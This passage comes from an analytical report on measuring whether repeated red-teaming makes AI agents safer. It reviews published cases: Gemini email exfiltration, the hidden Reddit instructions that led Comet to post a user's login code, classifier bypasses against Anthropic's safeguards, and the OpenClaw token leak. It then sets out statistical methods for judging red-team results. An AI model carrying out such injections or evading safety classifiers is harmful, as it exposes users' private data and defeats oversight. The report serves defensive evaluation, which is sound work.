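Google's response to prompt injection is better documented at the model level. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an automated red team that attacks each version of Gemini. In the main scenario, Gemini handles a user's email and has private information, such as a passport number, in its context. One email is from the attacker, and the attack succeeds if Gemini emails the private information to the attacker. Several attack programs repeatedly rewrite the attacker's email, using Gemini's responses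 to improve it.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. One attack program, which was allowed to keep trying, had succeeded nearly every time against Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini 2.5 it succeeded in a little over half of the scenarios, a large improvement. The red team's findings led to this change unusually directly, because its attacks became training data, but the change was at the model level. Shi and colleagues don't present it as sufficient. They recommend combining it with other defences and warn that a more capable model isn't automatically more secure.

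The class of attack hasn't gone away since then, because Google DeepMind's cooperating attack agents still got through to Gemini 4 Argon in 2026.

In December 2025 Google announced a design for Chrome's browser agent that relies less on the main model. A second model checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites related to the task, and lets it click and type on only some of the sites it can read. Chrome asks the user before the agent makes a purchase or payment, sends a message, or visits a sensitive site such as a bank's.

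Only some of this is architectural in the sense used here. The checking model can make mistakes, and users can approve things they shouldn't. The restriction on sites is stronger, because the browser enforces it even if a page has completely taken over the agent. But where a model decides which sites belong to the task, the restriction depends on that model's judgement. Strangers may also be able to post on a permitted site. If the user asks the agent to reply to a forum thread, an attacker can hide instructions in that thread and collect the stolen data from the reply.

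Google presented the design as a general answer to prompt injection and credited earlier ideas, including CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern. This is good evidence that research on structural defences influenced a product, but we can't attribute the change to a particular finding against Chrome.

### Comet's fix, and the retests that broke it

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and act on them. In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then log in as the user.

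Brave published the dates, which makes this one of the few cases where outsiders can watch a fix fail:

- Brave reported the flaw on 25 July.
- Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix on 27 July.
- Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete.
- Brave tested again on 13 August, and the attack appeared to be blocked.
- Brave published its report on 20 August. It later added that further tests had shown the attack wasn't fully mitigated, and that it had reported the problem again.

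Brave's independent retest on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed Comet, but it covered only the attacks Brave tried that day. The fix didn't hold against a few more attempts, or slightly different ones. Perplexity didn't publish what it had changed, so we can't tell whether the fix was a filter that missed some wordings or a limit with a gap in it.

In October, Brave reported that Comet would also follow instructions written in a screenshot, in text too faint for a person to notice. The hiding place is new, but if we define the class by source and sink, this is the same class as before, because the source is still a web page the attacker controls and the sink is still an assistant that can act in the user's accounts. A filter that inspected only the text of web pages would have missed these instructions.

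Later that month, Perplexity described its defences, which included a classifier that scans content for hostile instructions, reminders to the model to keep to the user's request, and a step that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. The classifier and the reminders are patches by the definitions used here. The confirmation step is a control in the harness, and it would probably have helped against the Reddit attack, since a user who had asked for a summary might well question a request to post a reply. Brave has a commercial interest in a rival's failures, but it described the attack in enough detail for others to repeat it, and Perplexity responded with fixes.

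### When Anthropic restructured a safeguard

Some of the best claims that red-teaming led to a redesign concern misuse, where the user is the attacker and wants the model's help with something like a biological weapon. The most important attacks are universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests.

Anthropic protects its models with constitutional classifiers, which are separate models trained to spot harmful requests and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers from the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked several versions of these classifiers, before and after release. The testers got past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness.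 They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic says it then chose to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness.

Anthropic says clearly that a finding caused a redesign, while OpenAI does not say this as clearly about Safe Url or Lockdown Mode. But the statement comes from Anthropic alone and gives no date, design or measurement. AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm only that the two governments' work with the companies took place, and refer readers to the companies' posts for what changed.

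Anthropic published a new design in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The previous system checked the model's answers separately from the questions, so an attacker could ask for an answer in disguise, for example with harmless words standing in for dangerous chemicals. The new system checks the question and answer together. A first classifier that uses little computing power screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a second that uses more. The first classifier uses the model's internal activity as well as the text.

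Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. They found one high-risk weakness, but no method that got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. The design fits the problem Anthropic described in 2025, since a coded answer is easier to recognise beside the question that set up the code. The new system could plausibly be the restructuring, or have grown out of it, but the 2025 statement is too vague to confirm that.

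Even if it is, the redesign isn't an architectural change in the sense used for agents, because both stages depend on models recognising an attack. A restructured filter can be much harder to beat without removing that dependence. The 2025 post reports that the government testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

### What UK AISI's judgement of OpenAI rested on

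UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the full moderation system to be substantially stronger by the end.

The testers had far more access than an ordinary attacker. They used versions of the model without some of its guardrails, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and could switch off parts of the system to test the rest. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix configuration flaws that let harmful content in or out unchecked, and others led it to retrain classifiers or correct how it enforces bans. OpenAI also measured its monitoring against the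 universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, which is close to using them as regression tests.

UK AISI based its judgement on how hard the attacks had become to develop. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so someone trying this on the real product would probably be noticed and banned before finishing.

The testers' judgement that the system was harder to attack in August than in May is worth taking seriously. They knew the system better by August, so their attacks should have become easier if the safeguards had stayed the same. They also had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.

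But nobody published the number of flags, the hours each attack took or the success rates at the start and end. The judgement is also available only in OpenAI's words. The argument about bans was a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers' accounts. A patient attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts, or develop most of the attack on a different company's model. UK AISI could still find universal attacks at the end, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "harder to defeat".

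### How far this carries over to agents

Testers who can see the harness, switch off individual layers and retest a week after a fix will find more than testers who get two weeks with the finished product. This way of working transfers well to the mail assistant, whose red team could ask for the same access.

The argument about bans applies poorly to attacks on email agents. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has to keep typing suspicious requests into the product, and each one may raise a flag. But an attacker who practises on his own mailbox looks to the company like a customer whose assistant opens a lot of links, and when he attacks someone else, the only account involved is the victim's.

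Filtering is also harder in an agent. A classifier for biological misuse covers a fairly narrow subject, and few honest users need step-by-step instructions for a pathogen, while a hostile email can read like any other. However, an agent's developers can put a limit in the harness, which the designers of a conversation filter can't do because the harm is in the text of the answer itself.

### One open-source flaw, from advisory to code

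OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through a web page or messaging apps. A program called the gateway passes the user's commands to the agent. In early 2026, OpenClaw's developers published an advisory, CVE-2026-25253, about a flaw in the control page. If a user opened a link to the page that included a gateway address, the page immediately connected to that address and sent it the user's stored access token. An attacker could send someone a link with the address of a server they controlled, collect the token and use it to take over the victim's real gateway. The attacker could then turn off the agent's sandbox and run commands on the victim's computer.

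The mistake resembles Copilot's. In both products, a value inside a link took effect without the user agreeing to anything.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in release 2026.1.29. The change, which is public, makes the page ask the user to confirm before it connects to a new gateway. This counts as architectural because the control is in ordinary code and works whatever the model outputs. But it is one of the weaker kinds, since a user who clicks "confirm" out of habit will still send the token. A stricter design would never send a stored token to an address that came from a link.

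Related flaws appeared within weeks. In February, another advisory described a tool that let the agent supply a gateway address, with too few restrictions on where it could point. The developers limited it to the user's own gateway and one address set in advance, the stricter kind of rule. Later that month, the security company Oasis showed that a malicious website could connect to the gateway on a visitor's computer and guess its password, because the gateway didn't limit attempts from the same machine. Release 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw.

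Whether this class of attack came back depends on how we define it. Nothing suggests that the original link worked again. But if we define the class by its source (any web page the user visits) and its sink (control of the gateway), it includes the website attack, which came less than a month after the first fix. That attack never passed through the confirmation window, just as the mail assistant's image loader never passed through the switch, so the window itself didn't fail.

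Outsiders can check much of this, which they can't do with Copilot. They can read the change and see that it asks the user about the connection instead of forbidding it. They can search the rest of the code for other places that accept a gateway address, which is how someone might have found the February flaw in January. They can also run the reversal test by installing the releases from before and after the fix, opening the same link in each, and checking whether the token is sent. A regression test based on this would open the page with a stranger's address and fail if any connection started before the user agreed. It would catch this flaw if it returned, but it would have missed both of the later ones.

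If Microsoft's code were public, outsiders could have done an equivalent search after EchoLeak, looking for approved sites that fetch web addresses on request. OpenClaw's code is public, but it doesn't show how many users have installed a fix.

### The cases compared

The table rates the evidence that each change happened and worked, and gives recurrence by source and sink wherever the product is an agent.

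| Case | Level of change | Strength of evidence | Did the class return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Copilots | Unknown; Microsoft doesn't describe the fixes | Good that patches shipped, weak on what they changed | Yes, both for prompts in links and for approved sites that pass on requests |
| Gemini | Model-level | Fairly good, but from the developer's own tests | Yes; stronger attackers still succeed |
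| Chrome's agent | Partly architectural | Weak; the developer's description of a design | Unknown |
| Comet | First fix unknown; later ones mostly filters and confirmations | Good that the first fix failed, weak for the later ones | Yes, within weeks |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Redesigned filter | Moderate; long red-teaming, reported by the developer | Testers found another universal jailbreak in 2025; timing relative to the redesign unclear |
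| OpenAI's misuse safeguards | Filters, configuration and enforcement | Moderate; outside testers' judgement without figures | Universal attacks remained possible but took more work |
| OpenClaw | Architectural, but dependent on the user | Strong; public code | Yes, by another route within a month |

Counting the rows doesn't show that most fixes fail, because they include only cases that somebody chose to publish. Security companies write about attacks that worked, and researchers who try and fail to break last year's fix rarely write about it, so recurrence looks more common than it is. The companies that make the agents have the opposite incentive and prefer to describe findings they fixed, which is probably why the accounts of the two government collaborations are so favorable.

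Many cases are missing from this table. Two more advisories from 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827*, describe leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same generic terms, so either leak could be a repeat of EchoLeak or something new. Work by hired red teams is even harder to see. Microsoft says it promptly resolved what Casaba Security found when testing nine versions of Copilot, but its public summary doesn't name any of the findings. The table therefore omits those fixes, which would be the best evidence in favour of red-teaming if they were architectural and have held.

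## How can repeated red-teaming be shown to work?

Suppose the mail assistant's red team makes 20 findings in 400 hours of testing in March and 5 findings in 80 hours in July. The number of findings per 100 hours rose from 5 to 6.25, even though a manager could present the drop in total findings as a 75% fall in weaknesses.

### Why a falling count proves little

Adjusting for hours is better than comparing raw counts, but a short round usually still has a higher hourly rate than a long one because testers tend to find the easy weaknesses first. If the team made 9 of its 20 March findings in the first 80 hours, the fairer comparison is those 9 against July's 5, and the assistant looks harder to break in July. The counts are also too small to show whether it really was. Five findings in 80 hours could easily come from a true rate anywhere from 2 to 15 per 100 hours.

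Hours are an even worse measure of effort when AI agents run the attacks, because a team can make thousands of attempts overnight. The number of attempts or the computing bill is a better measure.

Skill is harder to adjust for. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system by Ozment and Schechter, points out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked for flaws, how long they spent or how skilled they were. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few fixes may therefore mean that there was less to fix, or that fewer people were working on it.

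Even the way a red team divides work between model sessions can change its results. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, ran automated attacks in which language models diagnosed each failed attempt and wrote the next one. Attacks succeeded on 46.2% of tasks when the target agent's own session did both jobs, and on 57.3% when separate sessions did both. The highest rate, 63.2%, came when the target's session diagnosed the failure and a separate session wrote the next attack. The underlying model was the same within each comparison. A red team that reorganised its tools in this way between March and July could therefore report a large change in attack success even if the mail assistant had stayed the same.

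The scope and the assistant also change between rounds. A narrower scope usually produces fewer findings, while a new tool, such as a calendar, gives the team more to attack.

### How instructions and judges change the result

The wording of the team's instructions can also matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different risks in more or less detail, which gave 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five open-weight models.

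Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour, and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They also found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as changing the target model.

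The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Each of the five original exercises either had examples or didn't, so some other difference between them could explain the gap. The attackers were also language models trying to get harmful answers out of other models, and people attacking a mail assistant may respond differently to instructions. I still think Feffer and colleagues are right that exercises with different instructions aren't comparable, and the precaution takes almost no effort, since the red team can save its March instructions and use them again in July.

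Changing the judge can have a larger effect. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team from Microsoft Research in which a challenger model writes a test, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the target failed. To choose what to test next, the system draws a random number for each category of risk from a distribution based on the failures and passes the judge has recorded there so far. It then tests the category with the highest draw. This favors categories where the target has often failed, but still gives those with few tests a chance.

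Zhang and colleagues compared this adaptive search with static replay, which sends stored prompts to the target unchanged. The adaptive search found a higher failure rate in every target that had a static result. The gap was widest for agents with simulated tools, where static replay found almost no failures and the adaptive search found many in every target. Passing a static replay is weak evidence that a target resists attack, as is withstanding the fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried.

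But the adaptive failure rate isn't a good measure of improvement either, because the search concentrates on whatever fails. In one 99-test run, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial sweep went to the two weakest categories. If developers repaired both, the search would move to the next weakest, and the overall rate might barely fall. The rate also counts invented facts and needless refusals as failures, so it isn't an attack success rate.

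To study the judge's influence, the researchers tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with all 49 pairings of seven models as challenger and judge. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. With GPT-5.5 as challenger, writing the tests, the rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each pairing ran a separate search, so the judge affected which tests came next as well as how strictly they were scored. When all seven judges scored the same stored prompts and responses, the failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

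Six other models later reviewed 282 verdicts from one of the runs, in which Kimi was challenger, target and judge, and agreed with 98.9% of them. This supports the verdicts in that run, but the reviewers never saw GPT-5.5's tests, so it doesn't show that Gemini was right to count 77% of those as failures. Over the last 60 or so tests with GPT-5.5 as challenger, no judge's rate moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, but the rates stayed as far apart as before, so their stability doesn't show that Gemini was right either. Zhang and colleagues ran each pairing only once and call the gaps descriptive, so other runs might give different figures.

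The mail assistant's red team can avoid most of this problem by using the server log to determine success, as its fixtures already do. If it needs a model to judge other kinds of failure, it should use the same version in both rounds or rescore the old transcripts with the new version.

### The cross-test

A better way to measure improvement is to run both old and new attacks on both old and new versions of the assistant, with the same number of attempts each time. Suppose the company compares release 4.2, from March, with release 5.0, from the following January. It picks 100 scenarios that are possible in both releases, each with a user's request, a mailbox and some private data to steal. The attackers get 50 attempts at each scenario, and the company counts the scenarios in which private data leaves the mailbox by any route.

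The old attacks come from the automated attack tool the red team used in March, run with the same model and instructions. The new attacks come from its current tool. Both tools develop their attacks from scratch on each release, because attacks developed only on release 5.0 might depend on incidental details of that release and work poorly on the old one. The results below are invented.

| | Release 4.2 (old) | Release 5.0 (new) |
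|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 40 of 100 scenarios broken | 4 of 100 |
| New attacks | 70 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Without the cross-test, the company would have only the March result of 40 and the January result of 42, and it might wrongly conclude that ten months of red-teaming had achieved nothing. If it reran only the old attacks, it would see a fall from 40 to 4 and might wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

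Comparing 70 with 42 isolates the assistant's improvement against current attackers, because the attacks are the same and only the release differs. Release 5.0 is clearly better, since a gap of 28 scenarios is too large to be chance, but current attackers still break it in 42% of scenarios. The column for release 4.2 shows why the simple comparison was misleading. That release didn't change, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 40 to 70 because the attackers had improved.

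The four cells need 20,000 attempts in total. At the six cents a run that Debenedetti and colleagues estimated for AgentDojo in 2024, this would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of running the attack tools. Keeping the old release working is harder. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may withdraw it, and the company then can't complete the left-hand column. The company should therefore run each new attack tool on the current release before the supplier retires the model.

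If people wrote the March attacks, the company can only replay their stored messages. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that replaying them would make the new release look safer against those attackers than it is, because the attackers would have adapted. The row for new attacks doesn't have this problem.

Restricting the test to scenarios possible in both releases keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out weaknesses in new features, such as the image loader added in release 4.7. The company should test these features separately and report the results next to the table, because new features can make an assistant more dangerous overall even if it improves on every scenario in the comparison.

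### Planted flaws, outside attackers and staggered starts

The cross-test measures how well the assistant resists a particular set of attackers, but not how good those attackers are at finding weaknesses. To measure that, developers can plant known flaws in a test copy of the assistant, a method software testers call error seeding. For example, they might remove the switch for one type of attachment, or add to the approved list a site that forwards requests.

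Suppose the red team finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the real total, so there are about 20 real flaws and the team has missed about six. That estimate is rough, because a team that finds 7 of 10 planted flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. It is also probably too low, because developers can only plant kinds of flaws they have thought of, and other kinds are likely to be harder to find.

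Planted flaws are more useful for comparing rounds of red-teaming. If the team finds 7 of 10 planted flaws in March and 3 of 10 similar ones in July, a drop in real findings may reflect a weaker team. If it finds 7 both times, a weaker team is a less likely explanation for the drop. Developers need to plant new flaws for each round and keep them out of the released product.

Another check is to bring in new attackers from outside the company, because a team that has attacked the same assistant for a year may run out of ideas while weaknesses remain. The company can give the outsiders the same scope and number of hours as its own team, and enough documentation that they don't spend the first week learning how the product works. If the in-house team finds one new class of attack and the outsiders find nine, the in-house team's count was falling because it had run out of ideas.

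None of these tests shows that red-teaming caused an improvement. The assistant might have improved because the company switched to a better model. A company with many products can separate the two effects by randomizing the order in which its red team tests the products. This doesn't require holding back reports of serious weaknesses, because the red team can't test every product at once anyway.

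Suppose a company has 12 agents. Its red team starts work on four in January, four in April and four in July. A separate team measures the attack success rate on all 12 in January, before the red team starts, and again at the end of March. On the four agents in the January group, the rate falls from 50% to 25%. On the eight still waiting, it falls from 50% to 40%, perhaps because all 12 received a new model. The company can attribute about 15 points of the 25-percentage-point drop to red-teaming. It can repeat the comparison after the red team starts on the next four agents in April.

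The measuring team will sometimes find a serious weakness in an agent that is still waiting. It must report the weakness immediately, and the company should record that the agent received a finding early. Repairing one agent may also fix others that share the repaired component. Early reports and shared repairs both make red-teaming look less effective than it is. With only 12 agents, one unusual product could change the result considerably, so the company would need several rounds before it could trust the figure.

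### Estimating what nobody has found

A company may also want to know how many classes of attack remain. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time.

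Suppose two red teams test the same release of the mail assistant independently. One finds 24 classes of attack, the other finds 18, and 12 classes appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24 classes, or half. If it also found half of all the classes that exist, its 18 classes are half the total, so the total is 36. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

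24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together, the teams have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different classes, so about six of the estimated 36 remain undiscovered. Even if all the assumptions hold, the true total could be in the low forties by chance alone.

The main assumption is that a class the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. This is rarely true, because both teams will probably find the obvious attacks, and both may miss an attack that needs a skill neither has. Suppose another 20 classes work only through calendar invitations in Polish, and nobody on either team tries one. Neither team's list would change, so the formula would still give 36, although the true total would be 56. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. The problem may be worse with automated teams that use the same model to write their attacks.

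The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work. If one concentrates on links and the other on attachments, their lists will overlap less. With only three classes in common, the formula would give 144. The teams should have the same scope, work separately and define classes by source and sink before they compare lists.

A company with only one red team can instead use the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class. If the team has sorted 200 successful attacks into classes, and five classes contain only one attack each, the estimate is 5 / 200, or 2.5%.

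Of the 200 attacks, 195 belong to a class that also appears among the other 199, and five don't. An attack picked at random from the 200 therefore has a 2.5% chance of belonging to a class not found among the rest. The chance that the next attack belongs to a new class should be similar if the team keeps searching the same way.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology into software testing. Böhme worked with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software to see what breaks. He compared each input to an animal that an ecologist catches, and each kind of program behaviour to a species. Rare species in the sample provide the best evidence about species not yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the framework doesn't depend on a particular programming language or way of generating tests, which makes it reasonable to try on red-teaming.

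In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. From this, Böhme could predict that finding the next new path would take about 15 minutes.

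A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species. The square of the number seen once is divided by twice the number seen twice, and the result is added to the number already found. If the mail assistant's red team has found 30 classes, with five seen once and four seen twice, the estimate is 30 + 25/8, or about 33.

Böhme's own figures show that such totals can be inaccurate. They imply an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates generally became more accurate as testing continued, but a fuzzer generates millions of inputs, while a red team may have only a few hundred successes to estimate from.

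The Good-Turing estimate of 2.5% is the chance that the next success falls in a new class, given the same team, methods and release. An attacker with a different method might find a new class on the first try. Böhme similarly limits his claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate. There could also be many undiscovered classes that each come up very rarely, so the estimate doesn't mean that 2.5% of classes remain.

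Repetition can also lower the estimate. If 150 of the 200 successes are rewordings of one supplier's note, removing them leaves five unique attacks out of 50, and the estimate rises to 10%. PIPETTE's results suggest that automated tools often repeat a technique that works. The red team should therefore count each group of near-copies once. Otherwise, it could make its estimate look better just by rewording old attacks.

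### Do weaknesses run out?

Repeated red-teaming is more valuable if each flaw it finds leaves fewer for attackers to discover. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether this happens in ordinary software.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that the great effort people spend finding and patching flaws should noticeably improve software. He looked for this improvement in a public database of vulnerabilities. If a release has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, they should find fewer as the release gets older.

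Rescorla tested whether the rate of vulnerability discovery fell over time in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities each. None showed a clear decline. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a convincing decline only for 1999. He concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery.

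Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code to find when each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Developers fixed 51 of the 87 during the first six release periods, each about six months long, and 21 during the last six. The decline was statistically significant but slow. Measured from the start of the period, the median lifetime of the 87 was at least 2.6 years.

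The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla didn't find a decline, but his data were too noisy to rule out a slow one, and his best estimates sloped downwards for three of the four systems. Ozment and Schechter had better dates and a favourable case, but they couldn't measure how much effort went into looking for flaws. Some of the decline they found might have happened because people lost interest in old code.

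Later work supports a slow decline. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had estimated a faster decline from less data, and he added a note telling readers to use the newer, slower estimate. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both projects became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

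Repeated testing is less likely to deplete the flaws in an AI agent than those in OpenBSD, because the agent's model can change often. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was still unchanged after seven and a half years, so a fixed flaw usually stayed fixed. A company may replace an agent's model several times in two years, and each replacement can bring back old weaknesses or introduce new ones. The harness is more like ordinary software. If its code stays the same, repeated testing may well deplete its flaws, though each new tool adds more.

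A company could check this with Ozment and Schechter's method, by recording the release in which each weakness first appeared. The mail assistant's login-code leak through links was already present in release 4.2, while the leak through preview images arrived with release 4.7. If the same effort turns up fewer flaws in the older parts of the harness over time, red-teaming is probably depleting them. If new features add flaws just as quickly, the programme may only be keeping the assistant from getting worse. That is still useful, but the total count would make it look as if the programme had no effect.

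Rescorla also worried that publishing a flaw and its fix tells attackers about the flaw, which they can then use against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. If nobody else was likely to find the flaw, publishing it could do more harm than good. This worry applies less to hosted agents, because the company hosting an agent can repair it for everyone before anyone publishes the details, but OpenClaw's developers can't do that.

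### Raising the attacker's cost

If red-teaming keeps finding weaknesses, a company can aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this goal in their lessons from Microsoft's red team. It is more realistic than trying to remove every weakness, and progress can be measured, although few companies publish the measurements. UK AISI's judgement of OpenAI's safeguards was about the effort an attack would take.

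One way to measure the effort needed to break an assistant is to give several independent attackers the same goal and time limit, and record when each first succeeds. Suppose ten attackers get 40 hours each, and three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours. Those three took about 17 hours on average, but most of the attackers failed, so the median time to success is more than 40 hours. Reporting only the successes would make the assistant look much easier to break than it was. A good fix could even lower the average time among successful attackers, by stopping the slower ones and leaving only the fastest.

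The company also has to allow for attackers who use the same message on many people. The cost of each successful leak is roughly

*F* / (*N* × *p*) + *c* / *p*

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *N* is the number of messages sent, *p* is the chance that each one works and *c* is the cost of sending one. Suppose an attacker spends 40 hours developing a message, at $100 an hour, and sends it to 10,000 people at one cent each. If it works on 10% of them, each stolen login code costs about $4. If a code is worth $20 to the attacker, the attack pays. The same $4,000 might discourage someone who wanted a code from only one person.

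Now suppose the company retrains its model. Developing a working message takes 400 hours instead of 40, and the message works on only 2% of people. Each code now costs about $200, so the attack is no longer profitable.

This gain can disappear without any change to the assistant. If an automated tool cuts the development time from 400 hours to 20, the cost of each code falls to about $10, and the attack becomes profitable again. If the tool also writes better messages and their success rate returns to 10%, the cost falls to about $2, less than before the retraining.

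| | Hours to develop the attack | Share of messages that work | Cost per stolen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 10% | $4 |
| After retraining | 400 | 2% | $200 |
| After retraining, with an automated tool | 20 | 2% | $10 |
| After retraining, with a better automated tool | 20 | 10% | $2 |

A reduction of this size is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that chooses and runs attacks after a person states the goal in ordinary language. They claim it reduces weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without anyone writing code for the attacks. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool. Much of the time they claim to save went into assembling attack software, and Llama Scout is a model without a product's defences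 around it, so the time needed to break a well-defended agent may have fallen much less.

The same tools also make red-teaming cheaper, so a company can find and fix more weaknesses. But an attacker needs only one of the many weaknesses a defender has to find. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which went through repeated cycles of attack and retraining, as evidence that models remain vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds.

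Any measurement of attacker effort therefore needs to include the date and a description of the attackers' tools. The company should repeat the measurement whenever much better attack tools appear, even if it hasn't changed the assistant. For a limit in the harness, such as the mail assistant's switch, the useful measurement is how long attackers take to find a flaw in it or a way around it.
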